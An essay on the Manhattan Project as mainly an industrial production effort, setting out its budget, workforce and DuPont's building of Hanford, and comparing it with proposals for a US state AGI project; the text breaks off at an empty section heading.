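# The Manhattan Project as an industrial production effort, and what it implies for a state AGI project

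## Bomb material, the Army's project and the proposals for an AI equivalent

The Manhattan Project was the United States' effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The Army ran it from 1942 to 1946, and it produced the two bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Most of the project's work was manufacturing, although popular accounts dwell on the physicists who designed the weapons at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The sites in Tennessee and Washington State that made the material for the bombs took more than 80% of the money, and Los Alamos took about 4%. *The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the historian Wellerstein (2013), concludes from the project's accounts that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, made much the same point to Congress in 1945, saying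 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

Since 2024, American officials have held up the Manhattan Project as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. To see what such a program would copy, we need to know what the original involved, starting with the bomb material.

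### Uranium-235 and plutonium

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus, and found that this produced barium, a much lighter element. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. In a bomb, the reaction has to multiply through a lump of metal within about a millionth of a second, before the heat blows the lump apart. If the lump is too small, too many neutrons escape through its surface and the reaction stops. Any given bomb design therefore needs a minimum amount of material, below which it won't work.

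Two substances could serve as the fissile material in which a bomb's chain reaction runs. One is uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two are isotopes, forms of one element differing only in their number of neutrons, so they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Engineers instead had to exploit a difference in mass of a little over 1%. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* describes three ways to separate them. The first sends charged uranium particles through a magnetic field, which curves the paths of the lighter ones more. The second uses a porous barrier, which gas molecules containing the lighter isotope pass through more readily. The third uses a tall column with a heat source, and the lighter isotope gathers near the heat.

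Raising the share of uranium-235 in this way is called enrichment, and the arithmetic of the barrier method shows why it required factories. The method used uranium hexafluoride gas, whose molecules weigh 349 atomic mass units if they contain uranium-235 and 352 if they contain uranium-238. Gas molecules pass through fine pores at rates inversely proportional to the square root of their mass. A perfect barrier would multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by the square root of 352/349, or about 1.0043, on each pass. Enriching natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 by this method alone would take more than 1,600 successive passes.

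The other substance is plutonium, which barely exists in nature and has to be made in a reactor. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. The neutrons come from a slow, controlled chain reaction, which natural uranium can sustain if builders embed it in a substance such as graphite that slows the neutrons. The physicist Enrico Fermi's team first achieved such a reaction in Chicago on December 2, 1942. Plutonium's great advantage over uranium-235 is that chemists can extract it from the uranium around it, because it is a different element. But one pound of plutonium takes about 4,000 pounds of uranium, according to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*, and the uranium comes out of the reactor so radioactive that operators must handle it from behind several feet of concrete.

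### How the supply of material set the schedule

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) grew out of one of the wartime sites. Its institutional history, *75 years of science and technology*, treats amassing enough fissile material as the project's biggest hurdle. The shipping records support this. *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (Wellerstein, 2025) uses once-secret appendices to reconstruct how much enriched uranium the Tennessee plants had sent to Los Alamos by various dates. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

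| Date | Enriched uranium shipped so far (kg) | Hiroshima-type bombs it would fill |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 1944 | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| March 4, 1945 | 26.4 | 0.41 |
| May 20, 1945 | 44.6 | 0.70 |
| July 17, 1945 | 64.3 | 1.00 |
| September 9, 1945 | 104.4 | 1.63 |
| December 30, 1945 | 256.8 | 4.00 |

It took all three Tennessee enrichment plants, working together, to produce enough enriched uranium for the war's only uranium bomb. They reached that amount in mid-July, and the bomb was dropped on August 6. Wellerstein estimates that a second bomb of the same type would not have been ready until mid-September.

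The timing of the plutonium bomb followed the supply of material less closely. A bomb of the Nagasaki type needed about 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, and on Wellerstein's reading of a declassified graph, Los Alamos had received that much by the end of May 1945. The first test came on July 16. Production set the pace overall, but design work at Los Alamos accounts for part of this gap. In 1944 scientists had found that the uranium bomb's simple gun mechanism, which forms a critical mass by firing one piece of uranium at another, would not work with plutonium. They had to develop implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides, and they were unsure enough of it to use up a core on a test.

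Output kept climbing after the war, and by the end of 1946 the project had shipped enough uranium for 17 Hiroshima-type bombs. It had built a system for making bomb material continuously, and the first three explosions used only the early output. According to Wellerstein, Germany failed because it never came close to an industrial production program, although its physicists were not very far behind in their understanding.

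### The Army's project and its three sites

Until 1942 a civilian research office in Washington directed the American work, mostly through universities. That summer the government assigned the US Army Corps of Engineers, the Army's construction branch, to build the plants that would make fissile material. The Corps created the Manhattan Engineer District to do this, naming it after the location of its first office in New York City. General Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, took charge of the District in September.

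Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the District's daily business to that of a large construction company. Its staff bought land, awarded contracts, hired people, ordered materials and built housing. Unlike an ordinary construction company, it secretly spent hundreds of millions of dollars on processes that nobody had tried at scale. To save time, Groves and his staff settled the plants' designs before the research was finished, knowing that later findings would force changes.

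The District divided the work among three main sites:

- **Oak Ridge, Tennessee**, enriched uranium. Groves chose a river valley that was remote but near the labor of Knoxville, with cooling water and ample electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. Each of the three separation methods had its own plant there: Y-12 used magnets, K-25 used barriers and S-50 used heat. Oak Ridge also had a small reactor, X-10, which supplied plutonium samples for study and served as a prototype.
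- **Hanford, Washington**, made plutonium, in three large reactors on the Columbia River and in chemical plants that extracted the product. The first reactor started in September 1944.
- **Los Alamos, New Mexico**, designed and assembled the bombs. It depended on the other two for its material. Hanford's arrived by truck, normally once a week, after a drive of 36 hours.

Private companies, not soldiers, built and ran the large plants. The Department of Energy's *The Plutonium Path to the Bomb* explains that the Chicago scientists knew how to design a production reactor, but that building and managing one on an industrial scale required an outside contractor. Groves persuaded the chemical company DuPont to take the job. Other companies took on the uranium plants.

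### How companies make frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them. Each model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run sets the weights through a long computation in which software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

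All this takes compute, meaning computing power or the chips that supply it. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gives a sense of how much. It imposed reporting duties on companies that trained models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, while a hundred thousand such chips working in parallel would need less than twelve days.

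Companies therefore house the chips together in data centers, buildings with the electricity, cooling and networking to run them as one machine. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), a type first made for video games that also suits this arithmetic. Elon Musk's company xAI has been building gigawatt-scale power supplies around Memphis for clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an essay by an Army general and a fellow of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

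The final training run is only one use of these machines. Developers also use them to run many smaller experiments and to generate training data. Research compute is all the compute used to develop models, including the final runs. Running a finished model for its users is called inference, and every answer takes compute. Companies can often move the same chips from one use to another. A bomb uses up its uranium, and the next one needs as much again, whereas the weights of a finished model are a computer file that anyone who holds it can copy for almost nothing. Data centers resemble the production plants in size and electricity use, but nothing in AI corresponds exactly to fissile material.

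### The proposals that invoke the precedent

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made the best-known proposal in November 2024. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard.

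The recommendation then asks Congress to take two specific actions. The first is to give the executive branch the money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The second is to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the higher of the two priority grades that require American suppliers to fill certain government orders ahead of others. The recommendation contains no budget figure and does not call for a government laboratory or state-owned data centers.

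Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the program would have to run through "contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had themselves been contracts with industry. Others have read more state control into the proposal. The CSIS essay describes it as "a centralized, state-led effort", though the recommendation does not use those words. Hastings-Woodhouse cites it as a sign of growing official interest, then analyzes a far more drastic scenario in which the government takes direct control of all AGI development in a single project. A "Manhattan Project for AI" could mean either contracts with several competing companies or a single government project, and very different people would control the data centers in each case.

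The phrase "Manhattan Project 2" comes from Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, who used it at a news conference at Oak Ridge on February 28, 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's report of the visit confirms the wording. The Department of Energy's written statement that day, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), has a slight variant: "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project." Wright's department had a claim to the comparison, since it descends from the Manhattan Engineer District and still owns most of the main wartime sites. But Wright was describing a race and its urgency. The statement covered cooperation between the national laboratories and technology companies and the expansion of the energy supply, but it announced no program to build AGI.

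In that cooperation, private companies made the models and the state's scientists used them. At the day's main event, more than 1,000 government scientists at nine national laboratories tried out frontier models on research problems. OpenAI co-hosted the event, and its president, Greg Brockman, attended with Wright. The department's later Genesis Mission also applies AI to scientific research. Federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it by July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

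The comparison is still common. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both the Commission and Wright, finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric, and argues that they are leading policy astray. Whether or not it is a good guide to the dangers, the Manhattan Project is a precedent for organizing production, though an AGI project would start from a different position. In 1942 no plant in the world made plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so Groves had to find companies willing to build an industry from nothing. An American state AGI project, meaning a government-led national effort to build AGI, whoever owns or operates its parts, would start in a country where private companies already train the leading models and own most of the compute. If the Manhattan Project was mainly a feat of production, an AGI equivalent raises the question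 of who would do the producing.

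## Where the Manhattan Project's money and workers went

The standard breakdown of the project's spending comes from an appendix to *The New World*, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army at the start of 1947. Brookings, a Washington think tank, republished the totals for each site in a study of the cost of American nuclear weapons. Wellerstein listed those totals alongside the appendix's split between plant costs (building and equipping a site) and operating costs (running it). The figures cover 1942 to the end of 1945 and are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

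| Site or item | Total | Share | Plant cost | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oak Ridge, all parts** | **1,188.4** | **62.9%** | **882.7** | **305.7** |
| K-25 (barriers) | 512.2 | 27.1% | 458.3 | 53.9 |
| Y-12 (magnets) | 477.6 | 25.3% | 300.6 | 177.0 |
| Headquarters and central utilities | 156.0 | 8.3% | 101.2 | 54.8 |
| Clinton Laboratories | 26.9 | 1.4% | 11.9 | 15.0 |
| S-50 (heat) | 15.7 | 0.8% | 10.6 | 5.1 |
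| **Hanford** | **390.1** | **20.6%** | **339.7** | **50.4** |
| **Special operating materials** | **103.4** | **5.5%** | **20.8** | **82.6** |
| **Los Alamos** | **74.1** | **3.9%** | **37.2** | **36.9** |
| **Research and development** | **69.7** | **3.7%** | **63.3** | **6.4** |
| **Government overhead** | **37.3** | **2.0%** | **22.6** | **14.7** |
| **Heavy water plants** | **26.8** | **1.4%** | **15.8** | **11.0** |
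| **Total** | **1,889.6** | **100%** | **1,382.0** | **507.6** |

Clinton Laboratories was the research site at Oak Ridge, home of the X-10 reactor. The special operating materials were mostly uranium, along with refined graphite and fluorine. The heavy water plants made a backup for the graphite in Hanford's reactors. The graphite worked well enough, and the project used little of the heavy water during the war.

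Oak Ridge and Hanford together took 83.5% of the money, but that figure includes some things that weren't production plants. Excluding Clinton Laboratories lowers it to 82.1%. Also excluding Oak Ridge's headquarters and utilities, which leaves only Hanford and the three enrichment plants, lowers it to 73.9%. The share is arguably higher if it includes uranium, graphite and heavy water, which were all inputs to making fissile material. Adding the two budget lines for these materials to the total for the two sites brings it to 90.4%.

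The research share depends even more on what is included. Los Alamos alone accounted for 3.9% of spending. Adding the separate research and development line, presumably for work at universities and other outside laboratories, raises the share to 7.6%, and adding Clinton Laboratories raises it to 9.0%. Even with the narrowest definition of production and the broadest definition of research, production cost about eight times as much. The spending on plants probably includes some research too, since companies did development work while building them, but about $610 million of that $1.4 billion would have to be reclassified as research for the two totals to be equal.

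The table also starts too late to include the university research of 1940 and 1941, and it omits the Army Air Forces' work on the planes that carried the bombs. Brookings estimates that modifying 46 B-29 bombers, training their unit and supporting its base in the Pacific cost $76 million in 1996 dollars, about a third of 1% of the project's cost in the same dollars. The early research can't have added much either. Raising research's share from 9%, under the broadest definition, to 20% would take another $259 million, nearly two-thirds of what the project's leaders expected at the end of 1942 that the entire effort would cost.

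### Building the plants and running them

Plant costs made up 73% of the Manhattan Project's spending. Most of that went to building and equipping Oak Ridge and Hanford, which cost $1,222 million, or 65% of the total. Wellerstein sees this split as a sign that the project was mainly building a system for producing weapons. He cites a remark that the physicist Niels Bohr reportedly made on seeing Los Alamos, that the bomb couldn't be built without "turning the whole country into a factory".

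The split between plant and operating costs is less certain than the totals because Hewlett and Anderson don't define the two categories. Wellerstein guesses that plant cost covers construction and one-off costs such as big purchases of materials, while operating cost covers daily expenses such as labor and electricity. In the table, research and development is 91% plant cost, which seems odd because research is not construction. The project may have treated the research behind a plant as part of the cost of starting it up. Also, 80% of the cost of special operating materials falls under operating cost, which fits poorly with Wellerstein's guess that big purchases of materials counted as plant cost.

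The cutoff at the end of 1945 also raises plant cost as a share of total spending. Hanford's first reactor had run for only about 15 months by then, so its operating costs had had little time to build up. After ten years of running, plant cost would be a smaller share of the total for the same plants.

This also makes the cost of a single bomb hard to state. Brookings divides its figure for spending through August 1945, $20 billion in 1996 dollars, by the four bombs produced by then, and gets $5 billion each. But most of that money bought plants that kept producing afterward. A more useful figure would be the cost of one more bomb once the plants existed. Wellerstein, who has discussed the question with the Brookings study's editor, reports that nobody at the time seems to have tracked it.

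### Spending over time and the fivefold overrun

In November 1941 a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million, according to Atomic Archive. On December 16, 1942, Vannevar Bush, who headed the civilian research office in Washington, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that the full program would cost $400 million, which he called "a serious figure." He forecast enough material for six bombs in the first half of 1945. Roosevelt approved $500 million later that month.

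Monthly figures from *The New World* show how quickly the project outgrew these sums. The nuclear historian Stan Norris copied them out in a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The District spent $16 million in 1942, nearly all of it a transfer to Bush's office, then $345 million in 1943, $939 million in 1944 and $610 million in 1945. The peak month was August 1944, at $111.4 million. Cumulative spending passed Bush's $400 million in January 1944, a year and a half before the first test. (The monthly figures add up to $1,910 million by the end of 1945, about 1% more than the table of sites, so the two sets of accounts don't quite match.)

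The project spent more than half of this money before its plants had shipped much bomb material. By the end of September 1944 it had spent $1.06 billion, and a week later Los Alamos had received only about 4% of the enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The project's output at that point gave very little basis for judging it.

The project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, 4.7 times Bush's estimate, and $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. It also delivered less than Bush had forecast. By the end of June 1945 it had not shipped enough enriched uranium for one bomb, although it had plutonium for at least one. Haste raised the cost. The District fixed its designs early and largely skipped the pilot plants that manufacturers normally use to test a process at small scale. According to Atomic Archive's history, skipping them led to repeated shutdowns and "endless troubleshooting" in the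 full-sized plants.

*We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how secrecy let the project's cost grow without outside approval. Bush told Roosevelt that defending a budget request before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and the early money came from Roosevelt's discretionary funds. Officials turned away members of Congress, including then-Senator Harry Truman, who asked what was using so many resources. Later they told a few congressional leaders about the project so that those leaders could approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet. Open hearings probably would not have made the bomb cheaper, since nobody had built such plants before, but they would have forced someone to defend each increase.

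Even so, the project was a small part of the war's cost. In 1996 dollars, the United States spent $64 billion on tanks and $31.5 billion on conventional bombs, mines and grenades, compared with $20 billion on the atomic bomb through August 1945. The entire war cost about $3.3 trillion.

### Builders, operators and laboratory staff

Employment followed a similar curve. The numbers come from the personnel volume of the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, a 36-volume internal record. The Manhattan District counted its contractors' employees each month and sorted them into two groups.

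| Month | Construction | Operations and research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 87,732 | 33,907 | 121,639 |
| June 1944 | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| November 1944 | 51,937 | 59,289 | 111,226 |
| May 1945 | 34,815 | 68,928 | 103,743 |
| August 1945 | 25,903 | 62,490 | 88,393 |
| December 1945 | 8,153 | 46,564 | 54,717 |

When the project's total workforce peaked in June 1944, two-thirds of its workers were in construction. The number of construction workers had peaked in April at about 90,000. Plant operators and researchers outnumbered them from November 1944 onward, and their combined number peaked in May 1945. Oak Ridge needed far more operators than Hanford did.

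Laboratory staff are harder to count because the District put them in the same column as plant operators. Los Alamos is barely visible on the District's graph of employment by site, and Wellerstein reads its workforce there as a couple of thousand people at most. But the graph covers only contractors' employees, and many people at Los Alamos were soldiers. The Army unit there had places for nearly 4,000. Even if all those places had been full in June 1944, Los Alamos would have had less than 5% of the project's people, close to its share of the money.

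Physicists were clearly a minority even at Los Alamos, which popular histories treat as the home of the project's physics. According to Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, the laboratory's two physics divisions had about 20% of its staff in August 1944, while chemistry had 22% and engineering and ordnance had 28%. These shares are an imperfect guide to people's training, since many divisions mixed disciplines.

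Far more people worked on the project over time than the 125,310 employed at its peak. Wellerstein estimates from another of the District's graphs that there were about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, nearly five for every job at the peak, and more than 560,000 departures. Some people were probably hired more than once. He also estimates about 485,000 hires up to August 1945, assuming that the project replaced some 17% of its workers every month.

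That estimate is rough because the District's turnover rates each cover a single quarter, although Wellerstein presents them as averages for the whole project. Hanford lost 20% of its construction workers a month between April and June 1944, and Oak Ridge lost 17% a month between February and April. Oak Ridge had 46,600 construction workers that April, so a 17% loss meant replacing nearly 8,000 people a month. Operating staff stayed longer. Tennessee Eastman, which ran Y-12, lost 6.6% a month in early 1945.

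Only 2% of the construction workers who resigned from Hanford gave wages as the reason. Illness accounted for 26%, and the District blamed a quarter of those illnesses on dust. Others were moving away (19%), had found another job (14%), disliked the working conditions (13%) or had a sick relative (13%). The contractor fired one worker for every three who resigned, and three-quarters of those it fired had missed too many shifts.

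Total earnings still mattered to workers. In August 1943 DuPont cut the construction week at Hanford from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice, and more steamfitters and electricians began to leave. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week, after which turnover fell and recruiting picked up. The District concluded that longer hours, which meant larger paychecks, often kept workers better than recruiting drives or interviews with people who were about to quit.

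Skilled tradesmen were sometimes as hard to find as scientists. At one point Hanford and Oak Ridge needed 2,500 more electricians to finish on schedule, and ordinary recruiting could not find them. Groves, the War Department and the electricians' union arranged to borrow them from other employers for 90 days at a time, and got them within two months.

### Why the story became one about physics

Oppenheimer tried to correct the record in 1945. In the testimony to Congress that included the remark about "only scientists", he asked the members to note the role of industry and deplored the tendency of physicists "to pretend that with our own hands we actually did this job". Time reported that year that he also told senators that what happened during the war "was not science" but a "frantic and rather ruthless exploitation of the known". That remark was partly a defense of peacetime physics, which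 he wanted to free from wartime secrecy. His testimony about industry is stronger evidence, because he was giving away credit he could have kept.

By then the public had an official account with a different emphasis. Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the Smyth Report, by Henry DeWolf Smyth, the chairman of Princeton's physics department. Bush and other science administrators wanted citizens to know enough to debate atomic policy. Groves wanted to show everyone who had worked on the project what they could now discuss; anything missing from the report was still secret. Princeton University Press published an edition in September, and its 60,000 copies sold out on the first day.

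The rules that Groves and the report's editors drew up made it easier to publish physics than the working methods of the plants. Material could go in if it was already known, if others could easily work it out, or if it had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Fission and chain reactions passed easily because physicists around the world had understood them before the war. Wellerstein gives the barrier method as an example of what was left out. Smyth's chapter explains the principle and includes some basic calculations, which could make it look complete to a layman. But it has nothing on how to manufacture the barriers, and only a hint that uranium hexafluoride corrodes almost everything it touches. The solution, coating the equipment with nickel, was simple but too useful to publish in 1945. The chemistry for extracting plutonium from reactor fuel stayed secret until the 1960s.

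The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz gave this explanation in a 2008 dissertation. She also offered a second, that Smyth was a physicist and found physics the most interesting part. Wellerstein accepts both but thinks readers of Schwartz have underrated the second. Physicists had championed the project and held many of its top scientific posts, and another physicist edited the report. They could also reasonably argue that fission made this weapon new, whereas every modern weapon needs chemists and engineers. Storytelling also played a part, since, as Wellerstein observes, brilliant people racing to solve puzzles are more fun to read about than the construction of very large buildings.

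Some writers go further and treat the emphasis as a deception. Graham (2025) calls the report an intelligence operation that gave the world a "falsified story" in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, replied that the report's information was accurate and that its purpose was to show where the lines of secrecy lay. Smyth's preface supports von Hippel. In it, Smyth openly told readers that secrecy had affected "both the detailed content and general emphasis" and that many interesting developments were missing. He could not tell them that the omissions fell mostly on the plants, where most of the money and workers had gone.

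## How DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford

DuPont designed, built and ran all of Hanford, which took about a fifth of the Manhattan Project's money. The company had very little to start from. *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (Johnston, 2011) recounts that in the autumn of 1942 chemists had only micrograms of plutonium, too little to learn how to extract it, and nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction.

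Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction on December 2, in a stack of graphite blocks and uranium under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. They had cut the blocks with woodworking tools, and they controlled the reaction with strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, nailed to pieces of wood. The reaction ran for less than five minutes. A production reactor would have to run for months, shed enormous heat and discharge its fuel without harming the operators. The first one at Hanford, B Reactor, had a design power of 250 megawatts, more than a million times that of the Chicago reactor, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor*.

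### Why Groves wanted DuPont

Fermi's team was part of the plutonium project that Arthur Compton directed at the University of Chicago under the cover name Metallurgical Laboratory. Groves wanted an industrial company to direct the engineering, and he complained in his memoirs that the laboratory's scientists expected to direct it themselves.

The Army first chose Stone & Webster, a Massachusetts engineering firm. The scientists objected that its staff were too inexperienced. Groves agreed and turned to DuPont, which had its own research laboratories and normally designed, built and operated its own plants. Johnston explains that most chemical companies subcontracted much of this work. With DuPont, one company could be responsible for the whole job, and fewer outsiders would learn the secret. DuPont had also turned nylon from a laboratory discovery into a very profitable product, using a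 continuous process instead of a batch process. The Nuclear Museum reports that Groves expected the same ingenuity with plutonium.

DuPont, which critics had called a "merchant of death" for its profits from the First World War, reluctantly took the plutonium job for a fee of one dollar. Crawford Greenewalt, a chemical engineer who had managed the development of nylon, visited Chicago in November 1942 and found the physicists' plans alarming. They proposed to run their pilot reactor for a month, wait a week or two for its radioactivity to fall, and take it apart to recover the uranium. A remote-controlled saw would cut open the casing, and a crane with suction cups would lift out the graphite blocks. Operators could unload a larger, helium-cooled design without dismantling it, but two senior DuPont engineers questioned "whether it is even possible to build this unit".

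Greenewalt watched Fermi's experiment on December 2 and found it thrilling. Two weeks later DuPont's executive committee agreed to design, build and operate the plant.

DuPont could draw on departments that had built chemical plants together for years. It set up a new division, TNX, to decide what the plant had to do and later to run it, with Greenewalt as technical director. The engineering department drew the plans, bought the equipment and managed construction. DuPont also insisted on paying its people their usual salaries, because it doubted that its best managers would volunteer otherwise. Those salaries were 1.5 to 2.5 times what the government or a university paid for similar work.

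### The Chicago scientists' objections

Groves had wanted Greenewalt to become Compton's executive assistant. Greenewalt preferred to stay inside DuPont, although this left him with no authority over the physicists. He began moving the engineering to the company's headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware. He wrote in his diary that "we must infiltrate pile [reactor] design", even though DuPont wasn't very welcome. According to the Department of Energy's history, the scientists ended up "serving primarily as consultants".

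Eugene Wigner, who led the laboratory's theory group and had trained as a chemical engineer, made the fullest case against the company. He argued that his group had to guide every stage from design to operation, and that DuPont had too many other businesses to do the job well. He also accused it of trying to monopolize the nuclear industry, ignoring his advice and stalling work on a reactor that would use heavy water instead of graphite. He estimated that the company had delayed the project by four months. Wigner and another physicist, Leo Szilard, threatened to resign.

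Wigner was right to favor water cooling, as did his group. DuPont had first chosen helium because it believed it could finish that design soonest. Greenewalt feared that water might boil in the tubes or corrode the fuel, but according to Atomic Archive's history, he worried even more about helium, which needed a leak-free shell and compressors that might not arrive in time. In February 1943 he reluctantly adopted the Chicago group's water-cooled design. The physicists thus supplied the basic concept of the Hanford reactors, and DuPont turned it into a design that crews could build.

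In August 1943, Groves appointed a committee to hear both sides of the heavy water argument and settle it. DuPont argued that the graphite reactor would probably work, and that a second design would divert scarce scientists from it. The committee praised DuPont's work but recommended heavy water reactors as insurance, with a different contractor. Groves approved only a small experimental one near Chicago. Compton went through Wigner's charges one by one and told him that his hostility to DuPont rested on false beliefs.

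Fermi and Wigner also thought that DuPont was slowing the work by holding parts to needlessly strict tolerances. DuPont's machinists finished the graphite to within five thousandths of an inch, because small errors would accumulate across the stack and the holes for fuel and control rods had to line up. Groves asked the scientist Richard Tolman for an outside opinion. Tolman found that the company had already relaxed its standards in several places to save time, and advised it to look for more places to do so.

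Pay and status made this worse. In March 1944 Samuel Allison, then the laboratory's director, explained to DuPont why so few physicists would join the company to help run Hanford. They saw the process as a triumph of physics, disliked becoming subordinates in a company, and expected that working there would hurt their chances of an academic post. He offered to lend them to DuPont instead.

In the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, the DuPont chemist who handled relations with Chicago on reactor physics, plays down the friction and attributes most of it to inexperienced young scientists. His account is hard to reconcile with Wigner's threats to resign. But some of the scientists did come to value DuPont's work. Herbert Anderson, who had helped build Fermi's reactor, concluded that the project involved so many details that "only by having a huge engineering organization"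 could anyone attend to them.

### The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge

The laboratory had planned to build its pilot reactor in the Argonne forest, about 20 miles from downtown Chicago. John Wheeler, a physicist whom Compton had assigned to work with DuPont, calculated that an accident vaporizing the fuel could spread lethal radioactivity for five miles. About 8,750 people lived within that distance. DuPont moved the reactor to Oak Ridge without first consulting Compton, and the group planning the reactor also threatened to resign.

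This reactor, X-10, began making plutonium in November 1943. It was a poor model for Hanford's reactors because it was cooled by air rather than water. DuPont had chosen air while helium was still a possibility for Hanford, and according to Atomic Archive's history, a helium-cooled reactor would have shared important features with an air-cooled one.

People at DuPont disagreed about how much Hanford depended on X-10. *The Metal Fabrication Program* (1945), DuPont's history of the reactor fuel, states that Hanford's design was to depend very largely on data from Oak Ridge. Roger Williams, who headed TNX, told Groves the same year that this was a widespread misconception. The Oak Ridge laboratory's assignments in January 1944 support Williams on the reactors, since only three of the 32 concerned reactor design.

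The pilot plant mattered more for the chemistry. The staff spent three-quarters of their time that month separating plutonium from uranium that had been through the reactor, which nobody had done in quantity. DuPont also trained operators at X-10 before sending them to Hanford.

### Designing and building at the same time

In the last weeks of 1942, two DuPont engineers and an Army officer toured the western states to find a site. The requirements listed in the Manhattan District's design history included a manufacturing area of 12 by 16 miles, no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles, and plenty of water and electricity. The team recommended Hanford in early January. The government gave the residents 30 days to leave, according to the Hanford Site's official history, and construction began in March.

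DuPont's engineers "froze" one part of the design at a time, so that colleagues could work on the parts that depended on it and crews could start. They fixed the reactor's power, then the shielding, then the cooling system, most of it by early June 1943. A freeze could lock in a mistake, so where possible they kept the option of changing course. One part of the works could use either of two processes, so its designers could continue before researchers had settled which was better.

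Each reactor was a 36-foot cube of graphite with aluminum tubes running from front to back. The fuel was short uranium cylinders called slugs. Workers loaded the slugs into the front of the tubes, river water flowed past to cool them, and the used slugs came out at the back into a pool. After a period of storage, the slugs went to separation plants about ten miles away, where operators dissolved them and extracted the plutonium by remote control. DuPont planned four separation plants and built three.

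The designers allowed for failures throughout. Some pumps ran on electricity and others on steam, so cooling water would keep moving through the reactors if either supply failed. One reactor area had a plant to remove minerals from the water, and all three had equipment to remove dissolved gases. The Manhattan District later judged both treatments unnecessary.

### Fuel slugs and workers

The slugs caused trouble from the start. Before the war, laboratories had handled uranium by the gram, and DuPont now had to shape hundreds of tons of it without knowing how the metal would behave. A special purchasing group with almost complete freedom found outside firms, such as Revere Copper and Brass in Detroit, to form the metal into rods. DuPont's history of the program mentions contaminated metal, cutting tools that wore out quickly and uranium shavings that caught fire. Large amounts of water put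 the fires out, but small amounts made them worse. Nothing reliably controlled fires in the finer powder from grinding, so the shops burned it before shipping.

Because of secrecy, DuPont had to place orders before it could tell suppliers what the metal was or what dangers it carried. Its lawyers concluded that the company was legally and morally responsible for the health of the suppliers' employees, so it arranged medical examinations and had the government pay for masks and ventilation.

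Every slug also needed a sealed aluminum jacket, or can, to keep the uranium away from the cooling water. Working out how to can the slugs was one of the program's main difficulties, and DuPont gave the job jointly to its purchasing group and its specialists in manufacturing methods. Because a can might still fail, the designers gave each tube its own gauge so that operators could find a leak at once. A full load for one reactor was more than 60,000 slugs. The engineering department had nearly finished its part of the program by the end of August 1944, less than a month before B Reactor started.

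The construction camp was almost as hard to organize. According to Atomic Archive, it was at first a mass of tents and barracks where people had little to do, and many new arrivals soon left. DuPont and the Army recruited nearly 100,000 workers from across the country between 1943 and 1945, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, although the camp held only about 50,000 at its peak. The plant's permanent staff and their families lived in Richland, a farming village that DuPont and the Army turned into a planned town of 12,000. Segregation pushed Black workers to the east side of nearby Pasco, which lacked basic city services.

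### The spare tubes and the xenon

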